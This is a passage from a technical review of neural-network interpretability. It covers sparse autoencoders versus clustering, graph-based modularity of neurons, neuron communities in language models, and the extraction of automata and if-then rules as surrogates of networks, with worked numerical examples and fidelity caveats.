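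Yu and colleagues call this comparison complementary and don't treat SAEs as a rival baseline, because an SAE looks for separate features throughout the representation space, while the codebook sorts whole vectors into concepts for one task. Their caution is justified for other reasons too. Assigning each word to its strongest feature turns the SAE back into a clustering method and discards its main advantage, which is that it can describe a word with several features. Setting one feature to zero also changes the vector much less than removing the direction of a cluster's average. For example, if the vector is (4, 3) and the average is (4, 2), removing the average's direction shrinks the vector's length from 5 to about 0.9. A bigger change in the output may therefore only mean that more of the vector was removed.

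No method was clearly best in Garg and colleagues' comparison either. They removed the directions of the ten strongest SAE features and again measured the probe's accuracy. On Llama and Qwen, this lowered accuracy by at most 2%, while removing a hierarchical cluster's average lowered it by 5% to 24%. But on BERT's news topics, removing the SAE directions lowered accuracy by 64%, and removing the cluster's average lowered it by only 11%. Their codebook had the largest effect in five of the 12 settings, hierarchical clustering in three, a simpler codebook in two and SAEs in two.

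The choice of method may matter little for sorting texts by topic. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied an SAE with 128 features, four of them active per post, to embeddings of 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum. Each embedding is a vector that a model produces to represent a whole text. The paper reports that k-means and principal components found similar sets of features. However, its k-means comparison scored every post by its distance to every centroid, which removes the restriction to one cluster per post. The test for a match was also lenient, because two features only needed scores across posts that were more similar than randomly shuffled scores would be. Since the aim was to track what people discuss, the agreement is weak evidence about how the embedding model works.

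The distinction is even less clear for very small SAEs. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to reason step by step before answering. They averaged the activation vectors within each sentence of the reasoning and trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 features on these averages. They describe this as a form of subspace clustering. They assume that a sentence performs one to three functions, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, so they let a few features be active at once.

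Such small dictionaries are much more stable than large ones. Across five training runs of a 15-feature SAE from different random starts, 93.3% of the features matched between runs on average, compared with about 30% for large SAEs in earlier work. People can also check 15 categories by hand, and for one model 14 of the 15 labels matched a description written by a person. However, 15 categories can't capture distinctions as fine as BERT's two kinds of decimal number.

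An SAE's features are directions that explain variation in the model's activity, but they don't necessarily affect its output. Venhoff and colleagues therefore trained a separate vector for each category and added it to the activity of the base model, the version without the reasoning training. They did this only where the base and reasoning models predicted different next words, and they used the SAE to select the category. On mathematics problems, this recovered about 76% of the performance gap between the two models when the reasoning model had learned by reinforcement learning (practice with rewards), but only 11% when it had learned by copying another model's reasoning. The categories were of similar quality in both cases, so readable categories don't guarantee that a model's behaviour can be rebuilt from them.

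## Do a network's neurons fall into groups of their own?

The methods so far treat a network's recorded activity as a table, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and group the rows. Grouping the columns, or the weights that connect the neurons, can show whether the network itself has parts. If one set of neurons handled wheels and another handled fur, people could study each set separately. Ordinary training produces groups of neurons, but they are only weakly separated, and a group that stands out in the weights often has no function that people can identify.

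### A network as a weighted graph

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) look for groups of neurons using only the network's weights, without running any inputs. They turn the network into a graph with neurons as nodes and connections as edges. An edge's weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so a strong negative connection counts as much as a strong positive one. In a convolutional network, each node is a channel, which is one filter applied across the whole image.

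A good partition keeps heavy edges inside groups. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how far a partition into k groups X₁ to Xₖ falls short of this:

n-cut = W₁/vol(X₁) + W₂/vol(X₂) + … + Wₖ/vol(Xₖ)

Here Wᵢ is the total weight of the edges that leave group Xᵢ. To get vol(Xᵢ), we add up the weights of all edges at each neuron in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once for each end.

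Suppose neurons a and b in one layer feed neurons c and d in the next. The weights are 4 from a to c, −4 from b to d, 1 from a to d and 1 from b to c. The absolute values of the weights on each neuron's edges add up to 5.

| Groups | Weight crossing between them | N-cut |
|---|---|---|
| {a, c} and {b, d} | 2 | 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4 |
| {a} and {b, c, d} | 5 | 5/5 + 5/15 = 1.33 |
| {a, d} and {b, c} | 8 | 8/10 + 8/10 = 1.6 |
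| {a, b} and {c, d} | 10 | 10/10 + 10/10 = 2 |

Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's edge weight that leads out of it. For the best partition, this is 0.4/2, or 20%.

A real network has far too many partitions to try, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering. If A is the matrix of edge weights and D is the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total edge weight, the algorithm computes the k eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹A with the smallest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors give each neuron k coordinates, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar ones. K-means then groups the neurons by their coordinates. In the example, the first eigenvector has the same value for all four neurons. The second is (1, −1, 1, −1), which puts a with c and b with d. The algorithm usually finds a good partition in larger networks, but it isn't guaranteed to find the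 best one.

### Trained networks and shuffled ones

Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 groups and compared its n-cut with two baselines. The first came from untrained networks with random weights. The second came from shuffling the weights within each layer of the trained network, usually 50 times. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement, so this baseline shows how much of the grouping comes just from having a few large weights among many small ones.

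They also varied the training. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. Pruning sets small weights to zero, here until 90% of all weights are zero. The table shows averages over five networks. A lower n-cut means clearer groups.

| Network and data | Training | N-cut | N-cut after shuffling | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
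| Fully connected, digits | Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | Standard | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | Dropout and pruning | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, small photographs | Standard | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
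| VGG, small photographs | Dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The fully connected networks beat both baselines, since their n-cuts before training were between 10.2 and 10.4. The small convolutional networks beat only the random baseline (10.90 to 10.95). The standard VGG networks were much less clusterable than their shuffled versions, and only training with both dropout and pruning reliably reversed this. Penalties on weight size had erratic effects in all three architectures.

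Six published classifiers trained on ImageNet, including VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled versions. The margins were often tiny, such as 4.13 against 4.19 for ResNet-50. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut, 2.91, but its shuffled versions averaged 2.94, so its branching architecture accounts for nearly all of its low n-cut.

Even where the groups are real, they are far from separate. An n-cut of 8.35 with 12 groups means that about 70% of an average group's edge weight connects it to other groups. Before training, the figure is about 86%.

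Filan and colleagues suspected that groups form when a task has independent parts. To test this, they put two different digits side by side and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum. After pruning, these networks had an average n-cut of 8.46, well below the 9.18 of their shuffled versions. When both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, the gap was much smaller, 8.92 against 9.04. With pictures of clothing, the gap was again larger for the task with independent parts, but only slightly.

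Another experiment suggests that the groups need not correspond to concepts. Filan and colleagues trained ten networks without dropout on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels. All ten memorised the labels and, after pruning, had lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions. Their average n-cut was 8.75, slightly below the 8.88 for pruned networks trained on real digits. Networks that failed to learn a larger random dataset were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. Groups therefore seem to come from learning, even when a network can only memorise arbitrary labels.

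### Training a network to have groups

Filan and colleagues also trained networks to have clearer groups and measured the result with the same n-cut. This allows a rare direct comparison between groups found after training and groups encouraged during it.

The simpler method changes only the starting weights. It gives each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, multiplies the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6, and multiplies those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. This keeps the average size of the weights the same. Training then proceeds as usual. These are the results for fully connected networks on digits:

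| Training | N-cut | Share of a group's weight leading out | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.02 | 84% | 98.0% |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 74% | 98.4% |
| Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 70% | 97.9% |
| Tagged start and pruning | 5.75 | 48% | 98.3% |

The tagged start had a much larger effect than dropout and barely reduced accuracy. On clothing images, it lowered the n-cut of pruned networks from 8.69 to 6.27, again with almost no loss of accuracy. It had little effect in convolutional networks, although Filan and colleagues used a weaker version there. The tags are also random, so they set in advance which neurons belong together without giving any group a particular job.

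The second method adds a penalty during training, based on the eigenvalues of the matrix used in spectral clustering. Small eigenvalues mean that the graph divides easily. Rescaling neurons can distort this measure, as it can k-means clusters, so Filan and colleagues first standardize the neurons' scale. They tested the penalty on small networks and very small images of digits. With pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, but test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. They describe the loss as small, but the networks made over 50% more errors. Without pruning, accuracy didn't fall, but the networks were less clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves.

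### Neurons with similar connections

Neurons in the same layer of these networks aren't connected to each other, so a group of densely connected neurons has to span more than one layer. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) instead groups neurons within a layer if they connect to similar sets of neurons in the layers before and after. Two neurons can therefore belong to the same group even though neither affects the other.

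The method deletes weak connections and then fits a statistical model to the rest. The model estimates how likely each community's members are to connect to each neuron in the neighbouring layers, and how likely each neuron is to belong to each community. The method alternates between these two estimates, then draws a simplified diagram with one link for each bundle of connections between communities.

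Watanabe and colleagues tested the method on a problem with a known answer. They generated data from three independent networks with 15 inputs each, merged the data, and trained one network on all 45 inputs. The method recovered the three parts. It still separated them almost correctly when they added up to seven bundles of connections between the original networks, but began to fail at eight. A follow-up, *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), describes each community's role by its relation to the inputs and outputs, and tests this on similar networks with known groups.

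The results were less certain on real data. Watanabe and colleagues trained a network on statistics from 1,905 Japanese municipalities. In its diagram, one group of outputs, including births, deaths, marriages and unemployment, depended on inputs such as the numbers of households and of people moving away. The summary is readable, but nobody knows the true grouping, and Watanabe and colleagues say the field lacks a statistical test for such structures. In most of their synthetic experiments, networks with clearer communities also made smaller errors on new data, with correlations as strong as −0.72. On the municipal data the correlation was −0.03, so clear communities are not a general sign of a good network.

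They trained all these networks with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights towards zero, so the clean result partly reflects the training, as it did with the activity penalty in the Boolean task.

Choosing the number of groups is another difficulty. Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, avoids fixing this number by building a tree of neurons based on how each neuron's activity correlates with the network's inputs and outputs. Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, let a neuron belong to several groups at once. They factorise the activations of a trained ResNet-18 so that neurons, images and pixels share one set of concepts.

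### Do the groups do distinct jobs?

Several of the researchers behind the n-cut study later tested what the groups do. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) split each group by layer and compared each piece with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer. This is a strong control, because removing many neurons, or neurons from a critical layer, does damage even if those neurons have nothing in common.

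They first removed each piece and measured the loss in accuracy. Unusually many pieces did more damage when removed than random sets of neurons did, but the typical piece often didn't. In VGG-16, removing a piece found from the weights did roughly 1.5 times as much damage on average as removing a random set. In a smaller VGG network, it did only about half as much as removing a random set. Grouping therefore finds some important sets of neurons, along with many ordinary ones.

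If a group of neurons specialised in recognising trucks, removing it should harm recognition of trucks more than of other classes. Hod and colleagues found almost no such pattern, and removing a group usually spread the damage more evenly across classes than removing a random set of neurons. The groups did better on a test of shared visual features. The researchers optimised an image for each set to excite all its neurons at once, and they could usually excite the groups more strongly than the random sets.

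The size of that effect depends on whether the neurons were grouped using a graph of the network's weights or a graph of correlations between neurons' activity. In the smaller VGG network, the correlation-based groups scored about twice as high as random sets. However, neurons that tend to fire together are easy to excite together, so the grouping method partly accounts for this result. The weight-based groups in VGG-16 and VGG-19 provide better evidence because they were formed without activity data, but they scored only about 10% to 20% higher than random sets.

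Hod and colleagues recommend their tests for finding groups worth studying, but say the tests don't identify what a group does. Groups can be useful for one property and not another. In *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders*, McCallum and Grierson (2026) used k-means to group neurons across the layers of a network that generates music. The best group tracked tempo better than the best whole layer, but groups were no better than layers at encoding musical features jointly.

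### Training for separate modules

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, push separation much further. They measure clusterability as

C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights).

The best partition of the four-neuron example scores 32/34, or 0.94. A layer with no structure, split into k equal groups, scores about 1/k. Golechha and colleagues found that an ordinary image classifier reached only about 0.6 with two groups, where chance is 0.5.

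Training then minimised the usual loss minus λC, where λ sets the importance of separation. Each layer was divided into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons, without first searching for natural groups, because a better initial grouping gave no lasting benefit. On a small arithmetic task, a transformer with fully separated groups solved the problem completely.

In a small modular classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, individual groups became specialised. One group could recognise deer with the others switched off, and the network failed on deer without it. Hod and colleagues found almost no such link between groups and classes in ordinary networks. Golechha and colleagues also removed unnecessary connections to find the smallest working circuit for each class. The ordinary network's circuits had 61.25% more parameters on average than the modular network's. On handwritten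 digits, they were about 38% larger.

The effect on accuracy is harder to assess. Golechha and colleagues report accuracy above 95% for every CIFAR-10 class and no overall loss of performance, but they don't say whether they measured accuracy on training or test images. They probably used training images, because their network has only one convolutional layer and the much larger VGG networks in the n-cut study reached about 90% on CIFAR-10 test images.

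Small language models also became highly clusterable. With four groups, Pythia-70m's clusterability score rose from 0.24, about chance, to 0.97 after two rounds of additional training. In an ordinary GPT-2, about 30% of test cases needed more than one group for a correct prediction, compared with about 1% in the modular version. But Golechha and colleagues explain that any one of three groups was enough in many of the modular model's cases. Those groups were interchangeable, so separating the connections in this model did not give each group a different function.

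In a related approach, *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) gives neurons positions in space, penalises long connections in networks trained by reinforcement learning, and then extracts the modules that form.

### Small groups in large language models

Most of the clearest recent evidence for groups with nameable functions comes from methods that don't use the density of connections at all. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, look for neurons that matter for the same predictions. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a frozen language model, and proceeded in four steps:

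1. For each of ten million texts, estimate each neuron's effect on the predicted next word by multiplying its activity by the gradient of the prediction. Keep the top five neurons in each layer.
2. Link two neurons if they appear together in these lists much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. Divide the resulting graph into communities at six levels of detail, and keep those with at most 128 neurons.
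4. On new texts, remove the community and see whether the prediction changes. Then keep the community and remove nearly all the other neurons in the same layers, and see whether the prediction survives.

One community has six neurons, one in each of six layers, and favours words starting with a vowel when the preceding word is "an". Shilov and colleagues measured changes in the model's prediction with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 on random texts ending in "an". Keeping only those six and another four that are active in most contexts, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave 0.053. The rest of the model, including its attention layers, was still running, so the six neurons don't produce the word by themselves.

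Removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect. They appear to promote the same outcome, and several combinations of two or three are enough to preserve most of the behaviour. The members of such a group need not be strongly connected to each other, so a search for dense connections could easily miss it. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

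The method found thousands of communities of neurons, for tasks such as closing brackets, adding numbers and completing "each other". They explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of new texts, compared with 3% for random communities. Only 3.3% of texts had a community that explained at least 12 layers. Shilov and colleagues point out that their search may have missed groups. The search examines only the last word of each text, and at each level of detail it puts a neuron in just one community.

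Researchers can also start with the functions. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and found the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each task in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. Disabling one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

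The difference in damage is convincing evidence of specialisation. But even related tasks mostly have different top neurons, with an overlap of only 12.9%, so "the social reasoning neurons" are a loose collection. Han and colleagues also chose the domains from research on the human brain, so their method can't reveal a function they didn't test for.

Without such a list, someone has to name the groups afterwards. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B into modules and labels each one using a language model's summaries of the texts that activate it most. One of the modules in a ten-module division is "algorithmic programming", which splits into several when there are 20, including one for analysing and debugging code. The paper reports that every module has an interpretable function, but which functions appear depends on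 how many modules the analyst chooses, and summaries of the texts that activate a module most don't show what its neurons contribute.

Connections can still indicate a shared function. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) links GPT-2's attention heads, which move information between words, by the channels between them. The linked heads form five communities. All five induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, are in the same community in each of ten runs. If heads were assigned at random to communities of these sizes, the chance of this in a single run would be about 0.2%. However, every community has at least 19 heads, so the induction heads share theirs with at least 14 others. Two of the heads that copy names are in that community in every run, but a third head from the same known circuit never is.

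## Can clusters be turned into rules that reproduce the network?

A list of clusters describes a network's activity but doesn't predict anything by itself. Adding a rule for which cluster comes next and an output for each cluster turns the list into a surrogate, an imitation that runs without the network, so anyone can compare the two on any input.

Researchers have worked on this longest for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol, the network updates its hidden state, the activation vector that carries information forward. The usual surrogate is a finite automaton. It has a fixed set of states, including one start state, and each state has one arrow per symbol leading to the next state. The automaton accepts a string if it is in a state marked as accepting after reading the whole string.

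### A parity network and its automaton

Suppose the task is to accept strings of 0s and 1s that contain an odd number of 1s. An automaton needs two states for this, "even" and "odd". Reading a 1 switches the state, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged.

A toy network for the task has one hidden neuron, whose value h starts at 0. An input of 0 leaves h unchanged, and an input of 1 replaces h with 0.9 − 0.75h. The network accepts the string if h ends above 0.5.

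| 1s read so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0 | 0.900 | 0.225 | 0.731 | 0.352 | … | 0.498 | 0.527 | 0.505 |
| Answer | reject | accept | reject | accept | reject | … | reject | accept | accept |

The network is right for up to 13 ones. At 14, h has drifted just above 0.5, and the network wrongly accepts the input. It accepts everything from then on.

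*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), which also studies parity, treats each distinct hidden state as a state of the automaton. This gives a finite automaton only if enough hidden states coincide. In the toy network h never returns exactly to an earlier value after a 1, so we have to group nearby values:

1. Divide the range of h into cells, for example one up to 0.5 and one above it.
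2. Start at h = 0, in the low cell, and try both symbols. A 0 stays there, and a 1 leads to 0.9, in the high cell.
3. Continue from the first value found in each new cell. From 0.9, a 0 stays in the high cell, and a 1 leads to 0.225, back in the low cell.
4. Stop when no new cells turn up, and mark a cell as accepting if the network accepts its first value.
5. Minimise the automaton by merging states that no further input could tell apart.

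Two cells give the two-state parity automaton, which classifies strings of any length correctly. Ten equal cells give eight states, which minimisation merges into the same two. With 100 cells, the automaton still has 14 states after minimisation and reproduces the network exactly, including its mistakes. Choosing the simplest automaton therefore hides the network's mistakes.

### Recovering grammars with a grid

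In the early 1990s, Giles, Miller and colleagues used this procedure on networks with 6 or 10 hidden neurons in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They divided each neuron's range into q equal intervals, which gives qᴺ cells for N neurons, but the search visits only the cells the network reaches.

Giles and colleagues trained the networks on 1,000 strings labelled by a random ten-state automaton that they had not looked at. One network gave a ten-state automaton at q = 2, and another gave the same automaton at q = 2, 3 and 4. Other values of q produced automata that were all different and usually had more than 100 states. The researchers guessed that the small, recurring automaton was the right one, and it was identical to the one that had labelled the strings. The networks themselves misclassified a few of the 65,535 test strings, usually less than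 1%.

The extracted automaton therefore outperformed the network, as in the toy example, so it describes the grammar better than it describes the network.

In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) trained 25 networks on 1,000 strings each. On average, the networks misclassified 0.84% of strings with up to 15 symbols and 4.61% of strings with 100 symbols. They made more mistakes on the longer strings because their internal states became unstable. A perfect automaton for the grammar would therefore agree with the networks on about 99% of the short strings and 95% of the long ones. Omlin and Giles looked for the smallest q that explained the training data, which favors correct answers more than agreement with the network.

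### Splitting a cell only when an input requires it

A fixed grid quickly becomes impractical, since 50 neurons with only two intervals each give 2⁵⁰ cells. K-means avoids empty cells, but the user must choose the number of clusters in advance. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) starts with a single cell and splits it only when an input shows that it is too coarse.

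They build on L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking a teacher questions. The trained network is the teacher:

1. L* asks the network to classify selected strings, and proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers.
2. The program explores the automaton and the network's cells side by side.
3. If it finds a string that the two classify differently, that string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve the automaton.
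4. If one cell corresponds to two different states of the automaton, the program runs the network on strings that should tell those states apart. The network's answers either provide a counterexample or show that the cell needs splitting.
5. The process ends when the program finds no more conflicts or runs out of time.

Every state in the resulting automaton reflects a real difference in the network's answers. The automaton is built from those answers, and the cells only guide the search for counterexamples, so its states need not correspond to clusters in the network's activity. Weiss and colleagues could have returned the automaton built from the cells instead, but found that it often imitated the network less accurately.

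Automata were extracted from nine networks, each trained on a random language that takes an automaton at least ten states to recognize. Eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and one had 155. Average agreement with the networks was at least 99.8%, even on strings of 1,000 symbols, and each extraction took at most 30 seconds. Extraction using a grid with q = 2 did not finish in 1,000 seconds and often produced more than 60,000 states.

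K-means did badly on harder languages, even with up to 100 clusters. For strings of balanced parentheses, it roughly captured three levels of nesting, while the new method captured eight. For simple email addresses, it produced an automaton that rejected every string.

The email network had classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the new method found that the network accepted "25.net" as an email address, one of the errors that the test set had missed. The method then ran out of time. Its last automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings, so it did not explain the network. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent this network.

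Even when the search ends by itself, that doesn't prove the automaton and the network are equivalent. On the toy parity network, the search would stop at two states without trying 14 ones. In one of Weiss and colleagues' tests, it stopped at two states when the language needed five.

Researchers still use clustering for this purpose. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, list clustering methods for several kinds of automata, including probabilistic ones. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) uses k-means and splits a cluster if the same symbol leads its members to different outputs or destinations. However, the training objective for its network encourages nearby hidden states to play the same role, so the method's success might not carry over to an ordinary frozen network.

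### If-then rules from a pruned network

Feedforward networks process an input in a single pass and have no sequence of states to follow, so their surrogates are usually if-then rules about the input. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a review, notes that most methods assume discrete inputs, so they need an extra step to divide continuous values into ranges.

*NeuroRule* (Lu, Setiono and Liu, 1995) also divided the activity of the hidden neurons into ranges. In its main example, a network with four hidden neurons sorted 1,000 artificial records of people into two groups. The true rule depended on age and salary. For instance, people under 40 belonged to Group A if they earned between 50,000 and 100,000.

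They first changed the network by training it with a penalty on its weights, then repeatedly removing connections and retraining it as long as accuracy stayed above 90%. This left 17 of the 386 connections and three of the four hidden neurons. Without pruning, a hidden neuron has 86 yes-or-no inputs and thus 2⁸⁶ possible input patterns. After pruning, no neuron had more than five inputs, which allow at most 32 possible patterns.

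Lu and colleagues then clustered each neuron's values separately. A value joined the nearest cluster if it was within 0.6 of it, and otherwise started a new one. The three neurons had 3, 2 and 3 clusters, which makes 18 combinations. They computed the network's output for each combination and found that five led to Group A. Three short rules covered these five, for example "the second neuron is at 0 and the third at −1". Lu and colleagues worked out which inputs put each neuron in each cluster, and substituted these conditions into the rules. This gave four rules about age, salary and commission that matched the true rule exactly. C4.5, a program that learns decision trees directly from data, needed 18 rules.

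One step of this method is a useful check for any clustering. Lu and colleagues replaced every hidden value with its cluster's average, ran the rest of the network, and made the clusters finer if accuracy fell too far. This tests whether the differences within a cluster affect the result. However, they checked accuracy instead of agreement with the original outputs, so they would have missed a change that corrected one mistake and introduced another.

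The rules preserve the pruned network's accuracy. Lu and colleagues say the network was more accurate before pruning, but they don't report by how much. On five harder tasks, the pruned networks classified 91% to 93% of test records correctly, and C4.5 was more accurate on four of the five. *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) also prunes the network before clustering its hidden values. In both cases, the rules explain a network that was pruned to make rule extraction possible.

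### Automata for transformers

A transformer reads the whole string at once, so it has no hidden state that passes from one symbol to the next. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, therefore trained a recurrent network to imitate BERT's answers and its final activation vector, and applied Weiss and colleagues' method to this stand-in. They acknowledge that the resulting state transitions are a simulation of how the transformer works. These are some of their results:

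| Strings to accept | BERT's accuracy | Stand-in's agreement with BERT | Automaton's agreement with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "000" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Even numbers of both 0s and 1s | 53.1% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

The method worked well where BERT had learned the language. Recognising numbers divisible by 3 needs only three states, but the method gave an automaton with around 30. Zhang, Wei and Sun take such large automata as evidence that BERT had memorised patterns instead of learning the rule. However, this automaton disagreed with BERT on 31% of strings, so its size may be weak evidence of what BERT learned.

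The parity result shows that a surrogate can match a network that has learned nothing useful. BERT may have given almost every string the same answer, which a one-state automaton could copy. The automaton agreed with BERT on 99.6% of strings, but the stand-in it was derived from agreed with BERT on only about half. The automaton must therefore have contradicted the stand-in on about half the strings, so it can't have matched BERT by accurately imitating the stand-in.

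States are easier to find if the transformer outputs them. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained a transformer to output the current state after each step, on tasks with 60 states. The transformer could then compute each new state from the previous state and the next input. The researchers matched 90.0% of the neurons in the last fully connected layer to a state. The model's activity was similar when it reached the same state by different routes and clearly different for different states, with scores near 100% on both measures. This is good evidence of an automaton inside the network. However, the training data contained the states, and the researchers used the known transition rules to sort the neurons, so the method couldn't have discovered an unknown automaton.

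In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) applied k-means directly to the activation vectors of small frozen transformers trained to predict symbols from a random process with four hidden states. Each state has its own probabilities for the next symbol and the next state. X used four clusters, counted how often one cluster followed another, and compared these frequencies with the true transition probabilities. The table gives the KL divergence (lower is better) for three versions of the process, which differ in how clearly the symbols reveal the hidden state.

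| Version | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Shuffled cluster labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, an untrained transformer did almost as well, so the recovered transitions are weak evidence of what the network learned. Training helped only in the medium version. There, X also replaced the network's activity with a cluster's centroid and compared the resulting prediction with the correct one for that hidden state. The right centroid reduced the divergence from 0.385 to 0.188, while a wrong one gave 0.394. In the hard version, right and wrong centroids had almost the same effect. Yet the transformers predicted nearly as well as possible in all three versions, so a network can evidently handle a four-state process without having four usable clusters.

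*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical method, without clustering, for approximating a one-layer transformer by an automaton whose arrows carry numerical weights, with a bound on the error. The method needs a table of the model's outputs, with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending. With two symbols and beginnings and endings of up to ten symbols, the table has 2,047 rows and as many columns. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the two-word beginnings alone require 2.5 billion rows. Agarwal and colleagues have not been able to run the method on real transformers.

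### What a fidelity score guarantees

If a network has accuracy a and its surrogate has fidelity f on the same inputs, the surrogate's accuracy lies between

a + f − 1 and 1 − |a − f|.

The hair-colour network in *Cluster Paths*, for example, was 87% accurate, and the random forest that imitated it had a fidelity of 90%. Out of 100 portraits, the network gets 87 right and the forest gives a different answer on 10. The forest could get as few as 77 right, if the network was right on all 10, or as many as 97, if it corrects 10 of the network's 13 mistakes. A person who relies on the forest could therefore do much better or much worse than the network.

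The range of possible accuracies for the automaton is wide when either BERT's accuracy or the automaton's fidelity is low. For numbers divisible by 3, BERT's accuracy is 47.8% and the automaton's fidelity is 69.1%, so the automaton's accuracy could be anywhere from 17% to 79%.

Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. The k-means automaton that rejected every email address would agree with the network on only half of a balanced test set. On random strings, it would probably agree almost always, because hardly any look like email addresses. A fidelity score should therefore be compared with the score for always giving the network's most common answer.

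The two-state parity automaton agrees with the toy network on every string of ten symbols, so testing only short strings would not have shown that the two differ on longer ones. Agreement falls to 96% on random strings of 20 symbols and to about 51% on strings of 40, because most of these contain at least 14 ones.

A test set can also miss disagreements even when it is drawn from the right kind of input. If a surrogate matches the network on all of 2,000 random test inputs, the true rate of disagreement could still plausibly be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 cases in a million. These could well be the unusual inputs for which someone most wants an explanation. Weiss and colleagues' search for counterexamples is valuable because it looks for disagreements instead of waiting for one to appear in a sample.

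Rules can agree with a network on every tested input and still misdescribe how it reaches its answers. Zhang, Du and colleagues describe earlier work in which transformers solved parity by counting all the 1s and then checking whether the total was even. This shortcut fails on totals that never occurred in training. On familiar totals, it gives the same answers as a network that switches between "even" and "odd" after each 1. An automaton with those two states would have 100% fidelity to both networks on these inputs, but it would correctly describe only how the second one works.

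## How can one tell whether clusters describe the network or only the data?

K-means returns k groups for any set of points, so a list of clusters can't be shown to contradict the network, as an extracted automaton can. Groups that look meaningful are only weak evidence about the network, because the inputs contain groups of their own. For example, photographs of snow and of grass differ in colour before any network processes them, and a network that doesn't use colour may still preserve that difference through several layers.

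*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which are patterns in the recorded numbers, from features of the model, which the later layers use. Suppose a network treats its two inputs as independent, but in the data they always lie on a complicated curve. The activations will trace a version of that curve, and a clustering method will divide it into neat segments that play no part in the computation. Clustering can also miss features that the network does use. If ten neurons jointly approximate x², the next layer reads only one direction in their ten-dimensional space, and nothing in the activations distinguishes that direction from the others.

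Groups in the data easily survive a layer because its weighted sums preserve averages. If the layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix W, a group with centroid c becomes a group with centroid Wc, and two centroids that differed by d now differ by Wd. For a random W, Wd is almost never zero. The ReLU then distorts the groups but usually leaves them recognisable.

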